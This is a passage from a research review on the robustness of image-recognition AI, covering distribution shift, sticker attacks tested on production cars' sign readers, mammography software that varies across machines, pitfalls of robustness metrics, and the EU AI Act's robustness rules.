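All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares networks trained from scratch with networks pre-trained on other images. Pre-training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.1% to 82.6% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 52.6% to 67.8% on real-world datasets. Foundation models, trained on very large general collections, also did well on the controlled datasets and often less well on the real-world ones.

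*CNS-Bench* (2025) provides a partial counterexample to the 2020 findings. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal parts synthetic and ordinary ImageNet images became more accurate on a shifted real-world dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet itself. The result comes from one older network, but it shows that training on synthetic images can improve accuracy on real ones.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness altered these numbers enough to make classifiers that used them less accurate. Size alone has not removed the weakness that older corruption tests measured. However, these edits were also simulated, and *LAION-C* (2025) describes the generalisation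 of models trained on web-scale data as underexplored. It is unclear whether the weak correlations from 2020 still hold for such models.

### Stickers on road signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign reader, using subtly altered printed speed limit signs. Success against one car does not show how many others are vulnerable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They did not disclose which four they tested, but they named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

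Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had hidden signs from detectors other than the one they were designed against. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked on laboratory models. They made two versions of each attack, one to fool the detector YOLO v5 and one to fool Faster R-CNN. They then put the attack stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and drove each car past three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

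Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limit signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair three times with each of six attack versions gave 30 combinations and 90 runs. Without stickers, the cars displayed the right sign every time. With stickers, they still did so in every run of 28 combinations. In the other two, both involving the same car, the stickers hid the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% that the original papers reported against unfamiliar laboratory models.

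| Attack | Published success against unfamiliar models | Successful runs on cars | White-box success, average per video frame | White-box success, estimated for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 3 of 30 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 3 of 30 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 30 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attack with the best published result was the only one that never worked on these cars, although its developers had reported a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

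Part of the difference comes from what counts as success. Laboratory tests usually average over video frames, so an attack that hides the sign in half the frames scores 50%. But three of the four cars remembered a sign. When the researchers showed them a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and drove on, the cars still displayed it at the right place. One clear view is therefore enough to defeat an attack that tries to hide a sign. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, then

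chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, an attacker hides a sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Memory therefore protects against hidden signs but makes false ones more dangerous. The last column of the table uses the hiding formula, averaged over several driving speeds and detection times. The car trial didn't test false signs, so its low success rate doesn't show that false-sign attacks rarely succeed.

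The formula probably understates the attacker's chance of succeeding over the whole approach, because it treats the stretches as independent. A sticker that works at one distance may well work at the next.

Memory also can't be the full explanation for the cars' resistance. One car cleared the stop sign from its memory within 20 seconds and still resisted all six attack versions, while the only car that the stickers fooled did have a memory. It seems at least as likely that the attacks failed because the cars' networks differ too much from the ones the attacks were built on. The researchers could not check this because manufacturers keep the cars' networks secret.

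The low speed may have made the cars look safer than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Suppose it needs one second to store a sign, and the stickers have an 80% chance of working in each second. By the formula above, the attack then hides the sign in under 1% of approaches at 5 mph and in over 40% at 30 mph.

Three runs per combination are also very few. At 95% confidence, an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all the sales of each candidate brand, and one model may not represent everything its manufacturer sells.

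### Breast screening on different machines

Better numbers are available for medical software, because screening programmes keep every image and later learn who had cancer. The software gives each mammogram (breast X-ray) a score and flags those at or above a threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. ProFound AI is a commercial product with the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union. Radiologists had found 115 cancers at screening, and another 15 were found within a year. The best single threshold across all mammography machines was 23 out of 100.

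| Machine | Mammograms | Median score | Flagged at a threshold of 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at the machine's own best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 (90.5%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |
| GE | 5,136 | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Philips | 5,764 | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 (65.7%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) |

With only 35 cancers, the 95% interval for the Philips machine runs from 48% to 81%. The evidence on the scores is much stronger because it comes from thousands of images. After adjusting for age, breast density and other differences between the women, Blum and colleagues found that Philips images scored about ten points lower on average than the others. A company executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but the company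 has not published the details.

With a lower threshold for Philips machines, the software detected 4 of the 12 cancers it had missed. This result may be optimistic, since the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure the results. They suggest that clinics may have to stop using the software on some machines. The study simulated the software deciding alone, whereas the product is meant to assist radiologists, so it does not show that any woman's cancer went unnoticed because of the software.

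The direction of the error depends on the product. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three other commercial systems on Swedish images. When they set the threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When they did the reverse, false alarms rose by 63% to 442%. These systems tended to score Philips images too high relative to GE images, the opposite of what Blum and colleagues found. An auditor therefore can't correct for a make of machine without testing the product on it.

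The problem has also appeared in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial in which Google's system ran silently at 12 London screening sites, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using images from 2016. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

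Yet the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, was 0.98 both in the live trial and on the older images. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A uniform rise in all scores leaves it unchanged but sends many more healthy women for further tests, so reports that give only the AUC can miss this kind of failure.

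Even switching to a newer machine from the same manufacturer can shift the scores. In the retrospective part of the study, the system would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Google researchers led the study and reported this problem.

Some systems still perform well when conditions change. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes software that checks images of tissue slides for a lung cancer biomarker. The researchers scanned the same slides from one hospital system on three different scanners, and the AUC was between 0.870 and 0.884. This is close to a true perturbation test, since the tissue and the correct answer stay the same. The AUC was lower at two other hospitals, at 0.772 and 0.808, but each provided fewer than 100 slides, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

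*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies and reports worse performance on outside data in all of them. The size of the drop varied greatly. One system's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% at other hospitals, while another's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70% among older trauma patients.

### Incident records

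The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported just over 750 incidents. The growth could reflect more failures, wider use of AI, or more journalists writing about it.

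These totals cover more than robustness failures, because the database includes any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, even misuse of systems that worked as intended. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also includes job losses and misleading marketing. To identify cases caused by noise or an attack, an editor would need the input the system received, and preferably a copy of the system to run it on, but news stories seldom provide either.

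Manufacturers and hospitals also report suspected faults in medical devices after they go on sale. These reports depend on someone suspecting the software, and a radiologist who sees a low score on a single mammogram has no reason to suspect it. In the Swiss programme, researchers saw the pattern only when they compared thousands of scores by machine.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limits of studies based on public incident reports. The bias is probably severe for deliberate attacks. If a sticker on a stop sign keeps a car from displaying the sign, an attentive driver stops anyway and may soon forget it. After a crash, investigators would have to find the sticker before someone removed it, then show that the car would have recognized the sign without it. A company that discovers an attack may prefer to fix the weakness quietly,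 and an attacker who gets past a filter has good reason to keep silent.

Suppose, for illustration, that people notice one attack in ten, correctly identify the cause of one in five of those, and publish one in ten of the cases they identify. Each attack then has a 0.2% chance of entering a database. By the 3/n rule, a database with no recorded attacks would be compatible with up to 1,500 actual ones. An empty database is therefore not good evidence that attacks on road signs are rare, although they may be, since a vandal can just take the sign down.

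### Realistic inputs and known conditions

Incident records have the most realistic inputs, since they come from failures that happened in use. But they rarely include how many inputs the system handled, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Ten complaints about missed stop signs could indicate a serious defect if the cars had passed a thousand signs, or a very reliable system if they had passed a billion. The manufacturer may be the only one that knows how many signs the cars passed, and even it may not know how many failures went unreported.

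The car trial had 90 runs and tight control over light, speed and the position of the signs, so Wang and colleagues could attribute the two successes to the stickers with some confidence. But that control meant testing on a sunny rooftop with no traffic, and 90 runs were too few to detect an attack that works one time in a hundred.

Screening archives contain real images from a known number of examinations, but nobody assigned women to machines at random. In the Swiss data, each site used one machine at a time, so differences between sites could explain part of any difference between machines. Blum and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics they had recorded, but unrecorded ones could still have affected the results. Researchers can avoid this problem with slides by rescanning the same ones on each machine, but they could not justify X-raying thousands of women three times to test software.

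A silent trial like the one in London tests software under current conditions, but it measures some failures much faster than others. The first few weeks, with 3,678 examinations, were enough to estimate each service's recall rate to within about two percentage points. Missed cancers are far harder to count because the entire trial included only 73 cancers found at screening. A detection rate of 85%, for example, would have a margin of error of about eight points. Some cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss surface only years later, so the retrospective part of the study followed women for 39 months. By then, a clinic may have replaced its machines or updated the software.

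## What a single robustness score hides

Robustness results often reach buyers, regulators and the public as one number, such as 68% accuracy under attack. To get it, a tester has to choose a perturbation budget and average over many images. Many testers also average over several kinds of perturbation or divide by another network's results. Each step discards information that can change which of two networks looks better.

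### One budget out of many

Suppose a tester measures the accuracy of two models at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 20% | 61.7% |
| B | 85% | 65% | 45% | 65.0% |

Model A leads at 4/255 and model B at 8/255. B also has the higher mean, although it misclassifies three times as many unaltered images. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the tested budgets, the two robustness curves cross at about 4.7/255. A developer can therefore make either model look better by choosing the budget.

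The same thing happens with real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training. The table gives each network's accuracy under these attacks.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
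| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss, based on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranked first at a perturbation size of 1/255 and fourth at 8/255. These figures are upper bounds, so a stronger attack could easily reverse the order of the networks that scored 8% and 9%. The larger gaps are too large to be due to chance, because the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

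In theory, two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The proof places data points on a line at chosen distances from two boundaries, so it doesn't show that real curves cross this often. But results at a few budgets don't guarantee which classifier is more robust at the budgets in between.

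Leaderboard rankings also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from RobustBench's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2 perturbations, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places under ℓ∞ perturbations.

Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range. A fixed budget gives developers a reason to train for it. If everyone tests at 0.1, a training method can earn a high score by pushing each image's breaking point just past 0.1. For two networks, one trained on images of handwritten digits and one on images of clothing, Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve changed close to the budget used in training, which they treat as a possible sign of overfitting to that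 budget.

The same ε can also be small for one data set and large for another. Risse and colleagues found that the two closest images with different labels were 0.88 apart in ℓ∞ distance for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 for German road signs. The picture halfway between those two signs is 0.035 from each, and no classifier can give it both labels, so no classifier can be robust on both signs at a budget of 0.035, or about 9/255. This limit comes from the closest pair among 10,000 images, and most signs are much farther apart. Still, a budget of 0.3, which researchers often use for digits, makes no sense for road signs.

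Changing the norm can make two robustness curves cross or stop them from crossing. Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's robustness curve. But the amount of stretching depends on the classifier's weights. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in the ℓ2 norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Averaging over kinds of attack

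Suppose a network keeps 80% accuracy under each of three attacks. If all three break the same 20% of images, 80% survive everything. If each breaks a different 20%, only 40% do. The average is 80% either way. In general, if aᵢ is the accuracy under attack i, the share of images that survive all the attacks, called union accuracy, obeys

1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ) ≤ union accuracy ≤ the smallest aᵢ

*S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, mentions the upper limit when it reports union accuracy over three norms, but the true value can be far lower. In *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a network that combines several specialised parts classified 28.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under ℓ1 attacks, but only 18.2% under all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The network therefore classified about 10% of the images correctly under ℓ1 attacks but incorrectly under at least one of the others.

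A score for a single norm can be even more misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten RobustBench networks under several norms. On average, the networks' accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over the norms than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under each network's worst norm. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging for networks trained against ℓ∞ changes. These drops depend on the budget chosen for each norm, because a large enough ℓ1 budget would give any network a low accuracy.

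The widest comparison comes from Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Besides norm-bounded changes, the attacks included colour shifts and small spatial distortions. For each attack, they compared the network with a ResNet-18 trained against that very attack:

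score = 100 · (network's accuracy) / (ResNet-18's accuracy)

The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76. When Dai and colleagues instead took each network's lowest score, the best was 3.30. The top three networks by lowest score ranked fourth to sixth by average score.

The lowest of 180 scores can depend on a single attack. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but reduced the lowest one. Dai and colleagues traced the reduction to elastic attacks, which warp the image. Without those attacks, longer training raised the lowest score too. Adding one harsher attack to the benchmark could also reduce every network's lowest score, even if the networks hadn't changed.

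The appropriate summary depends on how the perturbation is chosen. An attacker who can try every attack on every image can reduce the model's accuracy to the union accuracy. An attacker who must use the same attack on every image can only reduce it to the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Rain and fog occur regardless of the model's weaknesses, so an average over them is reasonable if its weights match how often each occurs.

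### Dividing by a reference

The mean corruption error, which the section on corruptions introduced, divides a network's errors by AlexNet's. For corruption c at severity s, let E(s, c) be the network's error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich define

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over the five severities

mean corruption error = (1/15) · Σ CE(c)

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes the weights depend on a network from 2012. In an invented example, AlexNet's error rate is 90% under noise and 50% under altered brightness.

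| Network | Error in noise | Error under altered brightness | Plain average | Average relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 45.0% | 63.3% |
| Y | 50% | 38% | 44.0% | 65.8% |

Y makes fewer errors on average, but X gets the better score. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1.1 points for noise and by 2 points for brightness, because AlexNet already performed fairly well on brightness. If the reference network had the same error rate on both corruptions, Y would get the better score. AlexNet's strengths are no reason to treat brightness as more important than noise for a camera on a road.

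Other scores divide a network's accuracy by its own clean accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, use

R = (accuracy on perturbed images) / (accuracy on clean images)

They warn that a network that guesses at random would score a perfect 1. Their test had 100 classes, so such a network would be right on about 1% of both clean and perturbed images. The version of the corruption error that counts only the errors added by corruption has the same flaw, since corruption doesn't make random guesses less accurate.

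Laugros and colleagues therefore compare R only between networks with similar clean accuracy. Even modest differences in clean accuracy matter. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one both had R = 0.78 on images with altered brightness, but their clean accuracies were 73.3% and 69.4%, so they classified about 57% and 54% of the altered images correctly.

The lowest-score ranking by Dai and colleagues has a related problem. A program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change that. Its score would be at least 10 for every attack, well above the leader's 3.30. Dai and colleagues report that every network they tested did worse than random guessing on this measure. That result fairly shows how far the defences had to go in 2023, but a buyer who looked only at this ranking would choose the program that always answers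 "cat" over every network tested.

### Averaging over images

An average over a test set can hide complete failure on a small group. If a test set of 10,000 road signs contains 200 stop signs, a network that misreads every stop sign in fog can still score 90% by reading 91.8% of the other signs correctly. An update could also reduce accuracy on stop signs by 40 percentage points and still raise the overall score by one point, if accuracy on the other signs rose by 1.9 points.

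Such differences between classes do occur. RoMA's failure probabilities, for example, were much higher for cats than for trucks. A single score can also hide differences between other groups, such as images from different machines. In the Swiss breast-screening data, the software flagged 84% of all cancers at the common threshold, but only 66% of those imaged on the Philips machine.

Giving every class equal weight helps only a little. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has 43 classes, so a network that fails on every stop sign loses at most 2.3 points of average accuracy. Reporting the lowest class accuracy would reveal the failure, but that figure is noisy for rare classes. With 20 images of a sign, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

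Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how often perturbations cause errors on the images that fail. In 2019, Wang and colleagues illustrated this problem with an imagined network that classifies diseases from medical scans. It withstands every small change on 80% of the scans, but random noise often causes errors on the other 20%. If noise causes an error half the time on those, 10% of all noisy scans get a wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues would prefer a network that is right under 95% of random perturbations, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

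Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. They trained four networks, each in a different way, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with mild noise | Training with strong noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.9% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Uniform noise of up to about 8/255 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
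| Uniform noise about three times as strong | 57.6% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 86.1% |
| PGD attack, ε of about 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 40.1% |

Each network comes first in exactly one test. In mild noise, training with mild noise produces about a third fewer errors than adversarial training, but it helps very little against the attack in the bottom row. That row probably overstates robust accuracy, because the attack used only seven steps.

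### Chance and the order of a leaderboard

An accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 3 percentage points

Differences between neighbours on a leaderboard are often smaller than the margin of error. If ten networks all had a true accuracy of 60% and each was tested on its own sample of 1,000 images, the highest score would be about 62.4% on average and the lowest about 57.6%, so the table would seem to show a clear winner. With 10,000 images per network, the margin of error shrinks to about one point.

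Leaderboards usually test all networks on the same images, which makes comparisons more precise if the networks fail on mostly the same ones. Suppose X is right on 600 of 1,000 images and Y on 580. If X alone is right on 40 images and Y alone on 20, X leads by 2 points with a margin of error of 1.5, so the lead is probably real. If X alone is right on 160 and Y alone on 140, the lead is still 2 points, but the margin is 3.4. The published totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the leaderboard also releases the result for each image.

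Testing on more images doesn't correct for a weak attack, which may overstate one network's accuracy more than another's. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because two networks trained the same way can differ in robustness by chance.

### The area under the curve

A tester can avoid choosing a single budget by averaging accuracy over a range of budgets, which amounts to measuring the area under the robustness curve. With straight lines between the tested points, model A averages 63.8% and model B 65% from ε = 0 to 8/255, but A averages 82.5% and B 75% from 0 to 4/255. A has the larger area whenever the range ends below about 7.6/255. The tester still has to choose where the range ends, and that choice can determine which model scores higher, just as the choice of a single budget can.

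If the range of budgets extends until accuracy reaches zero, the area under the accuracy curve equals the average breaking point, counting images the network misclassifies from the start as zero. A few very robust images can dominate that average. Suppose one network breaks at 1/255 on 90% of images and at 60/255 on the rest, while another breaks at 6/255 on every image. The first network scores higher, with an average of 6.9/255 against 6/255, but at a budget of 4/255 its accuracy is 10% and the other's is 100%.

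Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks networks over a range of perturbation budgets ε rather than at a single one. At each budget, they take the highest accuracy that any network in the comparison achieved, and they call the resulting curve the defence frontier. They then rank the networks by the gap between each one's accuracy curve and the frontier across the range.

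This shows how far a network falls short of the best known result. But the frontier is the same for every network, so if all budgets count equally, adding up the gaps gives the same ranking as the area under the curve. That ranking still depends on where the range of budgets ends. Equal weights also give a change nobody could see the same importance as one that ruins the picture.

### Adversarial hypervolume

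Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a score in 2024 that also takes the network's confidence into account. At each of ten budgets up to 8/255, an attack looks for the change that most reduces p, the probability that the network gives the correct label. They convert p into

c = 1 + log(p) / log(m)

where m is the number of classes, and replace negative values with zero. For CIFAR-10, m is 10, so c is 1 when p = 1, about 0.7 when p = 0.5, and 0 when p is 0.1 or less. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under c across the budgets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over the images.

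Ranking networks by hypervolume can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, one network had an attack-measured accuracy of 72.35% and a hypervolume of 0.7019, while another had a lower accuracy of 60.27% but a higher hypervolume of 0.7502. Guo and colleagues suggest that the more accurate network may be less confident on difficult images, or more cautious throughout, and that such caution might itself be a sign of robustness, in which case the score would penalise networks for a strength.

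The formula can easily produce such reversals. Suppose one network, under attack at every budget, gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on every image and each wrong label much less. It classifies every image correctly, and its hypervolume is 0.60. Under the same attacks, a second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 70% of images and less than 0.1 on the rest. It misclassifies 30% of images, but its hypervolume is 0.70.

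Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number also changes the hypervolume, because it changes the network's confidence. The labels stay the same, so the network still fails on exactly the same inputs. Confidence is worth measuring if a later part of the system uses it, for instance to decide when to call a human. But as a replacement for robust accuracy, the hypervolume seems worse than the plain area under the curve, which changes only when the labels do.

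### Expected loss in a particular setting

A more promising approach starts from the place where the network will work. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, borrow the definition of risk from decision theory. The tester lists the conditions the system will meet, estimates how common each one is, and sets a cost for each kind of error. If ρᵢ is the average cost under condition i and αᵢ is that condition's weight, then

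risk = Σ αᵢ · ρᵢ, where the weights add up to 1

One example is a car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a street sign. Errors of the same size can cause different amounts of harm. Failing to detect a pedestrian, for example, is worse if the network also labels the ground around that person as drivable.

If 0.1% of images carry an attack at 8/255 and the rest are unaltered, model A is right on 94.9% of images and model B on 85.0%. If all errors are equally bad, B is the better choice only when attackers alter more than 29% of images. At an attack rate of 0.1%, B is better only if an error under attack is about 400 times as bad as an ordinary one. That could be true for a system that guards a building, but it is unlikely for one that sorts holiday photographs.

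Some papers add clean and robust accuracy together, as *S2O* reports. On that measure, A scores 115 and B scores 130. The sum ranks models as though attackers altered half of all inputs and every error were equally harmful, which few developers would defend as an assumption.

Expected loss makes such assumptions explicit, but the tester still has to get them right. In their case study, Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 networks on CIFAR-10 under sensor faults, random noise, simulated rain and fog, and three attacks. They took the mean of all the results, which implies that the attacks are about as common as the weather. They also counted changes of label rather than wrong labels, so a network was not penalized for giving the same wrong label before and after the input changed. The study demonstrates the calculation, but its final ranking is weak evidence of which network would be safest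 in use.

The frequency of attacks is the hardest weight to estimate, because it depends on the system's weaknesses. If a free sticker fools the system every time, more people will use it. A weight of 0.1% that was accurate last year could be far too low after someone publishes instructions. For language-model agents, the harm also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, so a per-attempt average would be the wrong input. The score gives zero weight to any condition that nobody thought to list.

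The separate values of ρᵢ are worth keeping. Schwerdtner and colleagues store the result for every image, perturbation and cost function, so a tester can change the weights later without running the network again. Developers can also use the stored results to diagnose failures. If a network misses pedestrians mainly in simulated rain, they can check whether the training images included enough rain.

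### Publishing the full profile

A full profile gives the robustness curve for each norm, the accuracy for each corruption and severity, and the results for each class, along with the number of images used to calculate each value. Readers can use it to compute the other summaries or apply their own weights.

A full table of results can mislead because it is so large. With 43 kinds of road sign, 15 corruptions and five severities, the corruption results alone fill 3,225 cells. If a tester compared two equally good networks in every cell at 95% confidence, about 160 cells would show a significant difference by chance. A developer or critic could then quote only the cells that support their case. The tester can limit this by naming the most important cells before the test, such as stop signs in fog, and collecting enough images to compare the networks reliably in those cells.

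If a profile shows that A is better on clean images and B is better under strong attack, the reader still has to judge how much each condition matters. Expected loss makes that judgement explicit, so the two approaches work best together.

### When one number is enough

Single scores have some advantages over long tables. Dai and colleagues built their leaderboard because earlier teams had tested defences on different small sets of attacks, so nobody could tell whose defence was better. A fixed test with a published score solves that problem and gives developers a shared target, which has probably contributed to the rise in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 since 2018. The drawback is that developers put their effort into whatever the score measures.

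A single score is enough to reject a system. If a buyer requires 90% accuracy under attack at a given perturbation budget and an attack within that budget reduces accuracy to 68%, the system fails regardless of its results at smaller budgets or in other norms, provided that sampling error is small. Accepting a system on one score is harder to justify, because the decision also depends on what the score leaves out.

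Choosing between two networks is simple when one is at least as accurate as the other under every condition that matters. In the experiment by Risse and colleagues, the network trained on a provable bound beat the one with wide margins in two norms at all three budgets in the table, so any weighted average of those results ranks it first. A score that divides by clean accuracy might not, because a network can improve that score by getting worse on clean images.

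The choice of budget is less of a problem when the setting determines it, which is rarely the case for attacks. An engineer who has measured a camera's noise can test at that strength and doesn't need to know what happens at ten times as much.

If the curves cross and the setting doesn't fix the budget, a weighted score can still decide between A and B. The tester should base the weights on the intended use and write them down before seeing any results, because a developer who can choose the weights afterwards could justify either one.

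## What laws and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make high-risk AI systems robust, but it sets no perturbation budget, test method or pass mark. It leaves these details to technical standards, and the European standard on robustness only became a separate project in August 2026. Until that standard exists, companies have to choose most of their own tests and thresholds.

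### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act dates from 2024 and treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act has five paragraphs:

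1. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
3. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that its own biased outputs influence its later inputs.
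5. The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

The Act therefore treats a blurred X-ray as a robustness problem, under paragraph 4, and an X-ray that someone has altered to fool the software as a cybersecurity problem, under paragraph 5. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to bridge such gaps between legal and technical vocabulary in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether paragraph 5 covers a job applicant who words a CV to trick a hiring system, because the applicant is allowed to submit a CV.

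The Act doesn't define "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible" numerically. It doesn't settle, for example, whether breast-screening software that misses a third of the cancers on one make of machine is resilient enough. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds before selling it. Providers must define these beforehand, and the thresholds must suit the system's purpose. Paragraph 3 of Article 15 doesn't require the instructions to include the level of robustness that the provider tested, but Article 13 does.

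These rules largely don't apply to a car's system for reading stop signs. The Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to be regulated by their own safety laws, and requires only that the Commission take Article 15 and the related requirements into account when it adds AI rules under those laws.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of products with digital components. Under its Article 12, which Better Regulation reproduces in *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, a high-risk AI product that meets the law's security requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The provider's declaration of conformity must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This provision does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a provider cannot use it to skip tests with noise or blur.

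### Who assesses a system, and from when

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, so a hiring system can reach the market without anyone outside the company reviewing its robustness tests. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. For medical devices and similar products, the notified body (an organisation designated by a national government) that already examines the product also assesses the AI in it.

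The provider must also compile technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. On robustness, it must include:

- the metrics the provider used and why they are appropriate
- the test procedures and the main characteristics of the test data
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the cybersecurity measures
- the system's known limits, including its accuracy for specific groups of people
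- the standards the provider applied, and its plan for monitoring the system in use.

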